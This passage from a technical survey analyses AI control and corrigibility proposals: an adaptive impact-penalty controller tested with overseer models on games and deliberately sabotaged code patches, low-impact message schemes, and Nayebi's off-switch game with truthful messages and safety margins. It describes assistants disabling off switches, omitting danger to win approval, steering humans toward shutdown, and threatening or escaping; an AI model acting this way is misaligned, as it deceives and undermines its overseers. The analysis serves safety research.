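5. It observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight: λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

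Here α is the target loss rate and η is the size of the adjustment. The penalty does not need AUP's SCALE term, because the controller adjusts λ to suit whatever units the overseers use.

Suppose a bold action has a utility of 0.9 and the baseline has a utility of 0.3. Three overseers score the baseline at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the bold action at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The penalty is the sum of the drops in their scores, 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4. The bold action gains 0.6 in utility, so the system takes it as long as λ is below 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With a target of α = 0.05 and a step size of η = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the target of one in 20.

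This penalty measures impact only through the overseers' opinions. It also penalises an action that the overseers rate as safer than the baseline as much as one they rate as more dangerous by the same amount. AUP's reason for penalising gains in ability does not apply to ratings of how safe an action looks.

### The bound on average loss

Overman and Bayati first prove that CCO is eventually safe. For each action, there is a weight at which its penalty cancels its advantage over the baseline, and λ̄ is the highest of these weights across all states and actions:

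λ̄ = max of (U(a) − U(a₀)) / Δ(a)

or 0 if no action has a higher utility than the baseline. At λ̄ or above, the system always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a penalty above zero for every action except the baseline, and a baseline that never causes a loss.

The bound follows from adding up the updates. After steps 0 to t, the weight has changed by η times the total of ℓ − α, so

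average loss = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η(t + 1))

The weight can rise only after a loss, and no loss occurs once it has reached λ̄. A single update adds at most η, so if the weight starts no higher than λ̄ + η, it never exceeds that value. Substituting this into the equation gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

With α = 0.05, λ̄ = 2, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the second term is 21/(t + 1). The bound is 0.26 after 100 steps and about 0.052 after 10,000. The bound therefore allows harmful actions in 5 per cent of steps, plus 21 more steps while the controller finds the right weight.

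Overman and Bayati show that those additional losses can occur by constructing a case with one harmful action and the baseline, in which the system keeps choosing the harmful action until λ reaches λ̄. With the numbers above, its first 22 actions are all harmful. Starting at λ₀ = 2 would reduce the allowance from 21 to 1, like starting Armstrong's dial at a high setting. The agent might then do little for a long time, since λ takes 200 harmless steps to fall by 1.

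The λ needed depends on how well the overseers recognise harm. If no action's utility exceeds the baseline's by more than B, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, setting λ to B/κ prevents all losses. With B = 1 and κ = 0.5, λ is 2. If the overseers barely distinguish the worst actions from the baseline and κ is 0.05, λ is 20, and the allowance grows from 21 losses to 201. If a harmful action gets exactly the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no λ can prevent it, so the theorem does not cover an agent that can fool every overseer in this way.

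If the controller learns of each loss up to D steps late, the allowance grows by D. Random errors in the reported loss add a term that shrinks over time, but consistent errors do not average out. For example, if a judge overlooks half of all violations, a reported rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of 10 per cent.

### Results in games and coding tasks

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain an advantage by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The loss counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the number in the least harmful option. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games:

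| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

At the 5 per cent target, violations in the first game fell from 21.5 to 6.2 per cent, and reward fell by about a quarter. The rates slightly above 5 per cent are consistent with the theorem, since 100 steps are too few for the additional allowance to become negligible. At the 15 per cent target, caution did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second.

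These games gave CCO an unusually good baseline. The researchers had Sonnet count the violations in every available action and used the action with the fewest as a₀. A system with that information could avoid violations without any overseers. In most real tasks, the least harmful action is harder to identify.

The coding test used 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the researchers secretly told it to misbehave in about half of the most thorough patches. Ten copies of Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch with only a few project files for context. The patch with the least effort was the baseline.

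| Setting | Harmful patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |

CCO met its target exactly but lost about half of the solved issues. The overseers contributed little to this result. A system that ignored them and took the most thorough patch in one case out of 11, chosen at random, and the baseline otherwise, would also accept about 5 per cent harmful patches. It would solve about 13.5 per cent of the issues, two or three fewer out of 300 than CCO.

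The close match between target and result is weak evidence that the overseers can spot harm, because the equation for average loss implies that the rate must approach α from above or stay below it as long as λ doesn't keep rising, even if the overseers' scores are poor. When Overman and Bayati repeated the test with models from the GPT-5.4 family and a 5 per cent target, the rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer and 4.7 per cent with ten. Better overseers should mainly increase the number of issues solved at the same rate of harm.

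The controller helps most when conditions change. In another coding test, the researchers raised the chance of a harmful patch from 20 to 80 per cent after 100 issues and lowered it again after 200. They compared CCO with a majority vote among the overseers, with an acceptance threshold that also adapted over time. During the dangerous period, CCO accepted harmful patches in 6.1 per cent of cases at the 5 per cent target, compared with 18.2 per cent for the vote.

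A gridworld experiment compared CCO with a fixed weight. The agent had to cross a field that was full of wildlife in summer and nearly empty in winter. Both versions used the same AUP penalty, with one auxiliary goal for each of eight species. CCO earned a reward of 70 with a violation rate of 22.9 per cent, while a fixed λ of 0.2 earned 62 with a nearly equal rate of 22.5 per cent. The fixed weight made the agent wait too long in winter.

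However, CCO did not reduce total harm. In sample journeys of 70 steps, it harmed fewer animals than the fixed weight in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), for a total of 116 compared with 107. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so the controller did not distinguish between harming one and harming several.

### Single actions and rare catastrophes

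The theorem limits a long-run average and does not guarantee that any single action is safe. A long harmless period lowers λ, which leaves the agent freer to cause harm later. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, λ would fall by 50 over 10,000 harmless steps, leaving it far below zero, and the system would then earn a bonus for departing from the baseline. In the coding test, Overman and Bayati did not let λ fall below zero. This preserves the bound because it can only raise λ. But if λ̄ is 2, an agent that behaved well until λ reached zero could still take 22 harmful actions in a row before the controller forced it back to the baseline.

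The guarantee also holds only if the baseline action is harmless in every state. The car on a winding road has no such action if the only alternative to driving is to let go of the wheel. The MACHIAVELLI experiment avoided this problem by counting only avoidable violations, so the least harmful option had a loss of zero even when it hurt someone.

Overman and Bayati state that CCO is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for those. For example, if designers set a target of one catastrophe in a million steps and keep λ̄ = 2, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the theorem allows 1 + 21 = 22 catastrophes over a million steps. Starting at λ₀ = 2 reduces this to two, but λ then falls by only 0.0000001 after each harmless step, so lowering it by 1 could take ten million steps. The controller can detect that a weight is too low only by observing a loss,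 and there may be nobody left to raise the weight after a catastrophe.

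## Truthful, low-impact messages that keep the task objective

If the penalty weight is high enough, an agent is safe because it does nothing. Designers could instead let the agent send messages and have people act on them, but a useful message also has an impact. If an AI names the drug that will cure a disease, people make the drug, patients live longer, and a broad impact measure penalises the AI for all of this. Armstrong and Levinstein add that even receiving a coherent message is strong evidence that the AI ran.

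They suggest three ways to exempt one wanted effect from the penalty while still penalising all others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead applies the penalty to the message too, requires the message to be true, and lets the agent pursue its task within those limits.

### Exempting the message

The simplest way is to leave the message, O, out of the comparison. The penalty then assumes that the same message went out with and without the AI:

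R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X is the event that the AI switches on, and V_w stands for the values of the chosen variables. The comparison only works if the message O could be sent without the AI, so the designers add a device that sends random text if the AI fails to start. The device would almost never produce the formula for a drug, but any probability above zero is enough, as with the gas that might block the switch-on signal.

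In the drug example, people who receive the formula make the drug in both futures, so the cure adds nothing to R. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, the copies exist only in the future with the AI, so R rises.

The exemption also covers any harm the message does. If the text persuades its reader to build a dangerous machine, R stays at zero, because the same text from the random device would have persuaded the reader too. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and call the message an unsafe output channel. Their method blocks the AI's other routes to influence, but someone still has to judge whether the message is safe.

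### Comparing success with a lucky guess

Designers could also put a person or a chatbot in the box to answer if the AI fails to start. A sensible message would then no longer be evidence that the AI ran. But the AI could minimise its impact by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the stand-in. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore condition on a later announcement of success instead of the message.

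In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI fails to start. Later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Let A be the announcement that it did. Without the AI, A has probability 1/1000. The penalty is the same as before, with A in place of O, so it compares a future in which the AI's pick won with one in which a random pick won.

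Suppose the AI's skill raises the chance of picking the winner from 0.001 to 0.25. The penalty doesn't count this 250-fold increase because it compares only futures in which the pick won. The owners' new wealth doesn't count either, since a lucky guess would have made them just as rich. But if the AI made its stock win by sabotaging the other 999 companies, the market would be very different from one in which a random pick happened to win, and the penalty would be large. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of an outcome that could have happened anyway.

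This works only if success is reasonably likely without the AI. Some stock always comes first, so a lucky pick can happen in an ordinary year. If the task were to double the world's food supply in a week, the few futures in which that happened without the AI would be so strange that resembling them would offer little protection. The designers must also avoid rewarding the AI for the announcement, which it could obtain by threatening the owners. They use the announcement only to select futures for comparison, and in a future without the AI it is a reliable sign of success.

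### Two AIs that each give half the answer

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to output the correct y-coordinate. Each AI's penalty covers only futures in which the other was never switched on.

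If Bob is off, nobody supplies the y-coordinate, so the laser misses no matter what Alice does. The correct x-coordinate therefore has almost no impact in the futures that matter to her, and she outputs it. Bob does the same with the y-coordinate. If each AI independently switches on with probability 0.999, both are on, and the laser hits, with probability about 0.998. If Alice tried to escape from her computer, the attempt would have effects even with Bob off, so her penalty would cover it.

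The arrangement fails if the AIs can observe each other. A robot that must act as if its partner were off, while watching the partner work, would need increasingly complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour would become unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from futures in which the other is off, and then apply it everywhere. But they found no easy way to exclude rules such as "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if Bob is on", which also fit those futures.

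Neither penalty covers harm that occurs only when both AIs are on. The AIs have no reason to seek or avoid such harm. If the correct coordinates would drop a piece of the asteroid on a city, both AIs would still output them.

### The off-switch game with messages

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, builds on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In that game, an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval, or shut down. The assistant and the human receive the same payoff, but the assistant is unsure what the human wants. It waits because it can learn something about the payoff from the human's decision.

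This reason for waiting can disappear when each player has private information and sees only part of the situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that an assistant that shares the human's goals may still act without asking in this setting, and that giving the human more information can make the assistant less willing to wait.

Nayebi adds messages to this version. A round goes as follows:

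1. Chance determines the true state S, which neither player sees directly.
2. The assistant receives an observation O_A, and the human receives an observation O_H.
3. The assistant sends a message m, which may be empty. It also chooses to act at once and disable the off switch, to wait for approval, or to shut itself down.
4. If the assistant waited, the human replies ON and the action goes ahead, or replies OFF and the assistant shuts down.

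The task is worth u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. Both values lie between −B and B.

For example, an assistant at a waterworks might propose restarting a pump. The assistant can see the pump's pressure and vibration readings, but the engineer who must approve the restart relies on the assistant's message.

Nayebi wants the assistant to be corrigible in the sense that Soares and colleagues defined in 2015. It should shut down when asked, do nothing to prevent people from shutting it down, do nothing to bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task. A one-round game can test all of these except the condition on successors.

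### Measuring truth and impact under uncertainty

Messages come from a simple formal language that describes the state and the assistant's observation. Each message m has a truth set ⟦m⟧, which contains every combination of state and observation that makes it true:

True(m, S, O_A) = 1 if (S, O_A) is in ⟦m⟧, and 0 otherwise

The assistant scores +1 for truthfulness if everything it says is true and −1 if anything is false. An empty message contains no false sentence, so it also scores +1.

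Ordinary AUP requires the agent to know which state it is in. Nayebi's extension, belief-AUP, compares averages over the states the assistant considers possible:

belief-AUP = (1/k) · Σᵢ |E under b_∅ of uᵢ(S) − E under b′ of uᵢ(S)|

Here u₁ to u_k are auxiliary utilities that score each state between 0 and 1. The assistant's belief about the next state is b′ after its move and the human's reply, and b_∅ if it does nothing.

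Suppose one auxiliary utility is 1 if the off switch works, and the other is 1 if the waterworks has a spare seal. The assistant is sure that the switch works and 80 per cent sure that there is a seal, which the restart would use up. If the assistant does nothing, the expected values are 1 and 0.8. After the restart, they are 1 and 0, so belief-AUP is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Nayebi assumed that the world stands still if the assistant does nothing. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi used a stepwise inaction baseline instead, so the assistant no longer loses utility for changes that would have happened anyway. Nayebi also suggests two auxiliary utilities in the newer version. One measures the best chance that anything other than the assistant could switch it off within a set number of steps. The other is 1 if the assistant's utilities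 and their weights remain unchanged.

### Five utilities and three conditions

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

| Utility | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | 20 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 12 |
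| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus belief-AUP | 6 |
| U₅, task | u_a if the action goes ahead, u_o if not | 1 |

Nayebi calls the sum lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same. An ordinary weighted sum doesn't have this property, so the weights must decrease and also satisfy three conditions:

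- W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) · α₅

For the proof to work, c_min has to be the value of U₄ for the smallest impact above zero. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights satisfy all three conditions:

- W1: 20 > 10 + 3 + 1 = 14
- W2: 10 > 3 + 1 = 4
- W3: 6 > (2/0.5) × 1 = 4

The limit B is essential for the same reason as Armstrong and Levinstein's ceiling on task success. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticises earlier proposals for a finite penalty on resisting shutdown because they lacked such a limit.

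### The proof by substitution

Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and has zero impact. He takes a policy that breaks one of these rules, replaces the offending choice, and shows that the total must rise even if everything else gets as bad as possible, so the original policy was not optimal.

Suppose the assistant sometimes acts without approval or shuts itself down. Either choice scores at most −20 + 10 + 1 = −9, with a true message, no impact and the best task outcome. Waiting scores at least 20 − 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, even with a lie, the maximum impact and the worst task outcome. Replacing either choice with waiting therefore gains at least 12. Nayebi assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so U₂ is 0 and needs no separate substitution.

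**A true or empty message replaces a lie.** An assistant that waits and lies scores at most 20 − 10 + 1 = 11, while one that waits and tells the truth scores at least 20 + 10 − 6 − 1 = 23, a gain of at least 12.

The true message with the least impact replaces the others. A true message with an impact of 0.5 scores at most 20 + 10 − 3 + 1 = 28, and one with no impact scores at least 20 + 10 − 1 = 29, so switching to the second raises the score by at least 1.

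These minimum gains are the safety margins in Nayebi's later theorems about imperfect agents and repeated rounds. The last margin is the smallest, and it shrinks further if smaller impacts are possible. If the smallest impact above zero is 0.1 instead of 0.5, W3 requires α₄ to exceed 20, and the weights above it must rise too.

Beliefs can shift by tiny amounts, so the smallest impact could be close to zero. In the 2026 version, Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step, so even a trivial change counts as a full step. Nayebi's other suggestion is to ignore impacts below a threshold and subtract the threshold from larger ones. By itself, this does not create a minimum penalty, because an impact just above the threshold still has a penalty near zero.

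The assistant defers for a simpler reason than in the original game. U₁ rewards waiting, regardless of what the assistant knows or how irrational the human is. *The Oversight Game* (2025), another model of human oversight, cites this approach as an alternative that does not require the assistant to be uncertain about preferences. The disadvantage is that the assistant asks for approval every time, even for trivial actions.

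### Choosing among the messages that remain

After these substitutions, the first four utilities contribute the same total for every remaining policy, which is 20 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 30 with the example weights. Only the task utility still varies, so the assistant chooses the true message with the least impact that maximises

E[P(ON | O_H, m) · u_a(S) + P(OFF | O_H, m) · u_o(S)]

The expectation is over the states and the human's observations. The probabilities describe how the human actually responds to each message.

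The construction preserves the task objective in the sense that Nayebi does not change u_a or u_o. The assistant still maximises their expected value, but from a smaller set of options. It may therefore do much worse at the task than an unrestricted agent, and it has no choice if only one message remains.

Suppose restarting the pump is worth 0.6 on average, refusing is worth 0, and neither changes any auxiliary utility. The engineer's reply depends only on the message:

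| True message | Chance of approval | Expected task utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.30 |
| "Pressure is normal" | 90% | 0.54 |
| "Vibration is high" | 20% | 0.12 |
| Both readings | 40% | 0.24 |

The assistant reports the normal pressure and leaves out the high vibration.

### When approval itself has an impact

The problems described here and in the next part come from applying Nayebi's definitions to the pump, a kind of case the paper does not work through. The first problem is that a message can affect impact only through the human's reply, because in the model the next state depends on the assistant's move and the reply, but not on the message. If the human replies ON, the task goes ahead and may well change something.

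Suppose the assistant knows that there is one spare seal and that the restart will use it up. If the engineer approves, one of the two auxiliary utilities falls from 1 to 0, so approval has an impact of 0.5 and refusal has none. With the example weights, the penalty for approval is 6 × 0.5 = 3, while its average task reward is only 0.6. The four messages in the table, from top to bottom, now contribute −1.20, −2.16, −0.48 and −0.96 to the total. The assistant reports only the high vibration, because that message is the most likely to make the engineer refuse.

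Condition W3 guarantees this preference by making the penalty for any impact larger than the greatest possible difference in task reward. So whenever approval has an impact and refusal has none, the assistant prefers the true message most likely to make the human refuse. In this game, refusing means switching the assistant off, so the assistant has a reason to bring about its own shutdown. Nayebi argues that truthfulness removes the incentive to use false reasons to talk people into a shutdown, but it does not stop the assistant from selecting true ones.

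The auxiliary utility for shutdown in the 2026 version does not solve this. Nayebi intends it to penalise any change the assistant causes in the chance that someone presses the switch. But the formula uses the highest chance of a press that anything in the environment could achieve. Persuading the engineer to press a switch that was already within reach does not change that maximum.

The example also contradicts the theorem's claim that an optimal policy always has zero impact. Even after the warning about vibration, the engineer approves the restart 20 per cent of the time, and no available message guarantees a refusal. The proof replaces each message with the one that has the least impact and assumes that this impact is zero. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that a true message with zero impact always exists.

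If approved actions never change an auxiliary utility, such a message exists, but then the penalty doesn't affect which message the assistant sends. In the version with several rounds, the assistant can also choose which action to propose, so it could achieve zero impact by asking permission to do nothing, which brings back the original problem.

Designers could try to measure only the message's effect by comparing each outcome with one in which the human gave the same reply without receiving the message. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption, this would allow useful work, but it would also leave the human as the only safeguard against the side effects of an approved task.

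Belief-AUP can count learning as an impact. Suppose the assistant is 50 per cent sure that a spare seal exists, and the engineer's reply raises this to 90 per cent. The expected value of that auxiliary utility rises by 0.4, although nothing in the waterworks has changed. The assistant then has a reason to prefer messages that lead to uninformative replies.

### A statement that is probably true

Whether a message is true depends on the state, which the assistant cannot see. The second substitution replaces a message only in states where it is false, but an uncertain assistant can't tell whether it is in one of those states. It has to send the same message in every state that fits its observation.

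Suppose the assistant is 98 per cent sure that the pump's casing is sound. A restart is worth 1 if the casing is sound and −1 if it isn't, or 0.96 on average. Saying "the casing is sound" raises the chance of approval from 40 to 90 per cent, which adds 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 to the expected task utility. The statement's expected truth score is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 instead of 1, which subtracts 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. The assistant makes the statement because the net gain is 0.08, even though there is a 2 per cent chance that the statement is false.

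All three weight conditions hold here, so they do not guarantee truthfulness when the assistant is uncertain. Raising α₃ would prevent this particular statement, but a statement with a smaller chance of being false would still be worthwhile. Designers could rule out such statements by allowing only those that the assistant's observation settles, such as "the casing sensor reads normal". The assistant could then report its observations but not the conclusions it draws from them.

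### True statements that mislead

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false, as the assistant did when it reported only the pressure. This matters most if the task utility is wrong, the case impact measures are meant for. If the task utility counts the water the pump delivers but not the danger from the vibration, the assistant gains by hiding the danger.

In the 2026 version, Nayebi answers that U₄ blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. This helps only if the outcome changes an auxiliary utility. Injury to a worker, for example, would not affect the off switch or the stock of seals. Where U₄ does reflect the outcome, it penalises approval equally whether the account given was full and honest or misleading.

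*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies changes to people's knowledge and beliefs that an agent's objective does not call for. An agent can create false beliefs by lying or by moving something without telling anyone. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs. In one example, Bob believes that a shopping mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. The mall is actually open, but there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant tells him only that the mall is open, he may go there and get infected.

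Their proposed solution gives a robot an additional reward when it finishes its task, in proportion to how well the human can then expect to do. This estimate takes into account what the human has seen as well as the actual state of the room. They tested it in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks a meal before the human comes in. The human can't see into closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The table shows how much additional reward the human lost:

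| Situation | Robot with task reward only | Robot that assumes the human sees everything | Robot that considers what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human looks for the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human looks for the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human looks for the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Human cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

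The robot that considered what the human had seen put everything back where the human expected it. It walked round the wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over, and it closed the cupboard so that the human would not find the food and eat it. None of the robots said anything, so all would have scored perfectly on Nayebi's measure of truthfulness.

These results show that an agent can avoid some misleading effects if it knows how people will act on what they have seen. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, but an agent outside the simulation would have to learn them. Their reward also penalises a false belief only if the belief makes the human do worse.

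Measuring truthfulness in language models has the same difficulty with omissions. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggested using factual-accuracy tests in the style of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Such a test scores what a model asserts, so it would not detect that the assistant had left out the vibration reading. Nayebi first presented the framework as "implementable", but wrote in the 2026 version that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

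### Why a corrigible assistant can still do harm

An assistant that always accepts correction is useful only if someone corrects it. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to humans implies the other, giving a counterexample for each direction.

In the first example, the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A perfectly corrigible assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and acts, for a value of −2. In the second example, the action has a small positive value and shutting down is worth 0. An assistant that disables its off switch and acts at once does some good, although it is not corrigible at all.

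Nayebi connects the two using conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Obedience means that the assistant shuts down when the human replies OFF. Vigilance means that the human replies OFF whenever, given everything they know, they expect the action to be worth less than a shutdown. Caution means that shutting down at the start has an expected value of at least 0.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the expected result is at least 0. If the action looks worse than a shutdown, a vigilant human refuses it and gets the value of the shutdown. If it looks at least as good, either reply is worth at least as much as a shutdown. The expected result is therefore no worse than always shutting down, which is worth at least 0 by the caution condition. In the first of Nayebi's examples, both vigilance and caution fail.

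The benefit in this theorem is the expected value of U₅, the task utility, so it doesn't include anything important that the designers left out of U₅. An assistant could have a positive expected benefit in this sense while breaking vases that people care about.

The theorem also demands a lot of the human. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, and they note that this still leaves room for other forms of manipulation. Nayebi instead assumes vigilance. A vigilant human must consider how the assistant chooses messages as well as the message itself. An engineer who knows that the assistant reports only favourable readings should treat its silence about vibration as a warning. If the engineer takes "pressure is normal" at face value and approves a restart that this silence should have ruled out, the vigilance condition fails and the guarantee does not apply.

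## Bounding the probability of a high-impact action by safety margins

The exact theorem about the five utilities assumes that the assistant has the right utilities and finds the best policy for them. Real agents learn approximate utilities and plan imperfectly, so Nayebi also proves a bound on how often a nearly optimal assistant breaks a safety condition. The bound uses the safety margins from the exact proof. Each margin is the least utility the assistant loses by breaking that condition.

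### From a margin to a probability

Suppose an assistant makes a high-impact choice with probability P, and each such choice costs it at least Δ₃ in utility compared with a harmless alternative. If it switched to the harmless alternative every time, its expected utility would rise by at least P × Δ₃. But if the assistant is nearly optimal, no change of policy can gain it more than some small amount ε. So P × Δ₃ ≤ ε, which gives

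P ≤ ε / Δ₃

Two kinds of error make up ε. The control error, ε_ctrl, is the gap in expected utility between the assistant's policy and the best one. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned total utility and the true one in any possible round. Nayebi combines them as

ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model

The table gives the margins for the example weights of 20, 12, 10, 6 and 1, with task utility between −1 and 1 (B = 1) and a smallest non-zero impact of 0.5 (c_min = −0.5). If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05.

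| Failure | Safety margin | Example | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval or shutting itself down | Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ | 12 | 0.004 |
| Lying | Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ | 12 | 0.004 |
| Having an impact | Δ₃ = −c_min·α₄ − 2Bα₅ | 1 | 0.05 |

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Here, this limits the probability of at least one failure to 0.05 × (1/12 + 1/12 + 1), or about 0.058.

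These numbers are slightly pessimistic. The factor of 4 arises because the proof converts the scores of two policies from true to learned utility and back, and each conversion can be off by ε_model. But Nayebi defines the control error in terms of true utility, so the conversions are unnecessary and the proof needs only ε_ctrl. It is more natural to assume that the assistant, which optimises the learned utility, comes within ε_ctrl of the best score on it. The proof then needs only two conversions, and the bound on impact falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

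The theorem also gives a lower bound on the expected task utility. Let g be the average task utility when no failure occurs. If the human is vigilant, g is at least 0, so the expected task utility in the example is at least −0.058. If g is 0.5, the expected task utility is at least 0 for any ε up to 0.29.

Like the exact theorem, these bounds hold only if a true message with zero impact is always available.

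### When small impacts are possible

In this theorem, a high-impact action is one with any impact above zero, so the bound weakens as the smallest nonzero impact shrinks. If that minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, Δ₃ falls from 1 to 0.4 and the bound on impact rises from 0.05 to 0.125. If it falls to one-third, Δ₃ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

Belief-AUP can assign much smaller impacts. At the waterworks, an action with a 1 per cent chance of using up the only spare seal has an impact of 0.005, so designers would need to raise the weight on impact above 400 to keep a positive margin.

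A more useful bound would cover only impacts of at least some size τ. Nayebi does not state one, but it follows from the same argument. An assistant that waits, tells the truth and has an impact of at least τ scores at most

α₁ + α₃ − τα₄ + Bα₅

With no impact, it scores at least α₁ + α₃ − Bα₅. The difference is at least τα₄ − 2Bα₅, so for an assistant that waits and tells the truth,

P(impact ≥ τ) ≤ ε / (τα₄ − 2Bα₅)

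The smallest possible impact no longer appears in the formula. With the example weights and ε = 0.05, the probability of an impact of at least 0.5 is at most 0.05, and the probability of the maximum impact of 1 is at most 0.0125. The formula applies only when τ is above one-third. Below that, even a perfect optimiser might choose an impact of size τ every time. An impact of 0.3, for example, has a penalty of 1.8, which is less than the 2 units of task utility it could bring.

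Nayebi's suggestion of rounding impacts up to a full step keeps the margin from vanishing, but it magnifies small errors. If the true impact is 0 and the assistant estimates 0.000001, the estimate is rounded up to 0.5. With a weight of 6, this gives a model error of 3, and the bound on the probability becomes (0.01 + 12)/1, or about 12, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Choosing other weights does not help, because the penalty for one full step is always larger than the margin. Rounding to the nearest step would tolerate small errors near zero, but small errors would then cause the same jump halfway between steps.

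### How accurate each utility must be

Keeping the model error to 0.01 requires much more accurate learned utilities, because the error applies to their weighted total. The example weights add up to 49, so if all five utilities can be wrong by the same amount, each has to be accurate to within 0.01/49, or about 0.0002. If each is accurate only to within 0.01, the model error can reach 0.49, in which case ε is 1.97 and the bound is again uninformative.

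Larger weights increase the margins but also magnify the errors. The conditions on the weights require α₂ and α₃ to be larger than α₄, and α₁ to be more than 1.5 times α₄, so the weights add up to more than 4.5α₄. If each utility can be wrong by e, then 4ε_model can exceed 18eα₄, while the margin for an impact of at least τ is less than τα₄. The threshold bound therefore can't fall below 18e/τ, whatever weights the designers choose. Limiting the probability of an impact of 0.5 or more to 1 per cent would require each utility to be accurate to within about 0.0003. Dropping the unnecessary conversions would double the allowed error, but the requirement would still be very strict.

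### Several rounds

The multi-step theorem covers an assistant that plays the off-switch game for T rounds and maximises the discounted sum of the five weighted utilities. Changing one bad choice can now affect every later round. In the worst case, the later rounds all go from the best possible score to the worst. If B_max is the largest score a single round can have, positive or negative, the loss is at most

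ε₀ = 2B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

The theorem requires each margin to be larger than ε₀, so that correcting a choice always pays overall. The probability of any failure in T rounds is then at most

ε_γ · C_Δ · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ), and C_Δ is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over the three margins.

In the example, B_max is 49 and the smallest margin is 1. The table shows how the possible future loss depends on the discount factor:

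| γ | Possible future loss, ε₀ | Smaller than the margin of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | No |
| 0.5 | 98 | No |
| 0.97 | 3,169 | No |

The condition holds only if γ is below 1/99. Turner and colleagues used discount factors of 0.97 in SafeLife and 0.996 in their gridworlds.

Other weights would not help much. The margin Δ₃ is always less than α₄, even if the smallest impact is 1. Three weights are larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄ and ε₀ is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. The rule that α₁ exceeds 1.5α₄ lowers this limit to 1/10.

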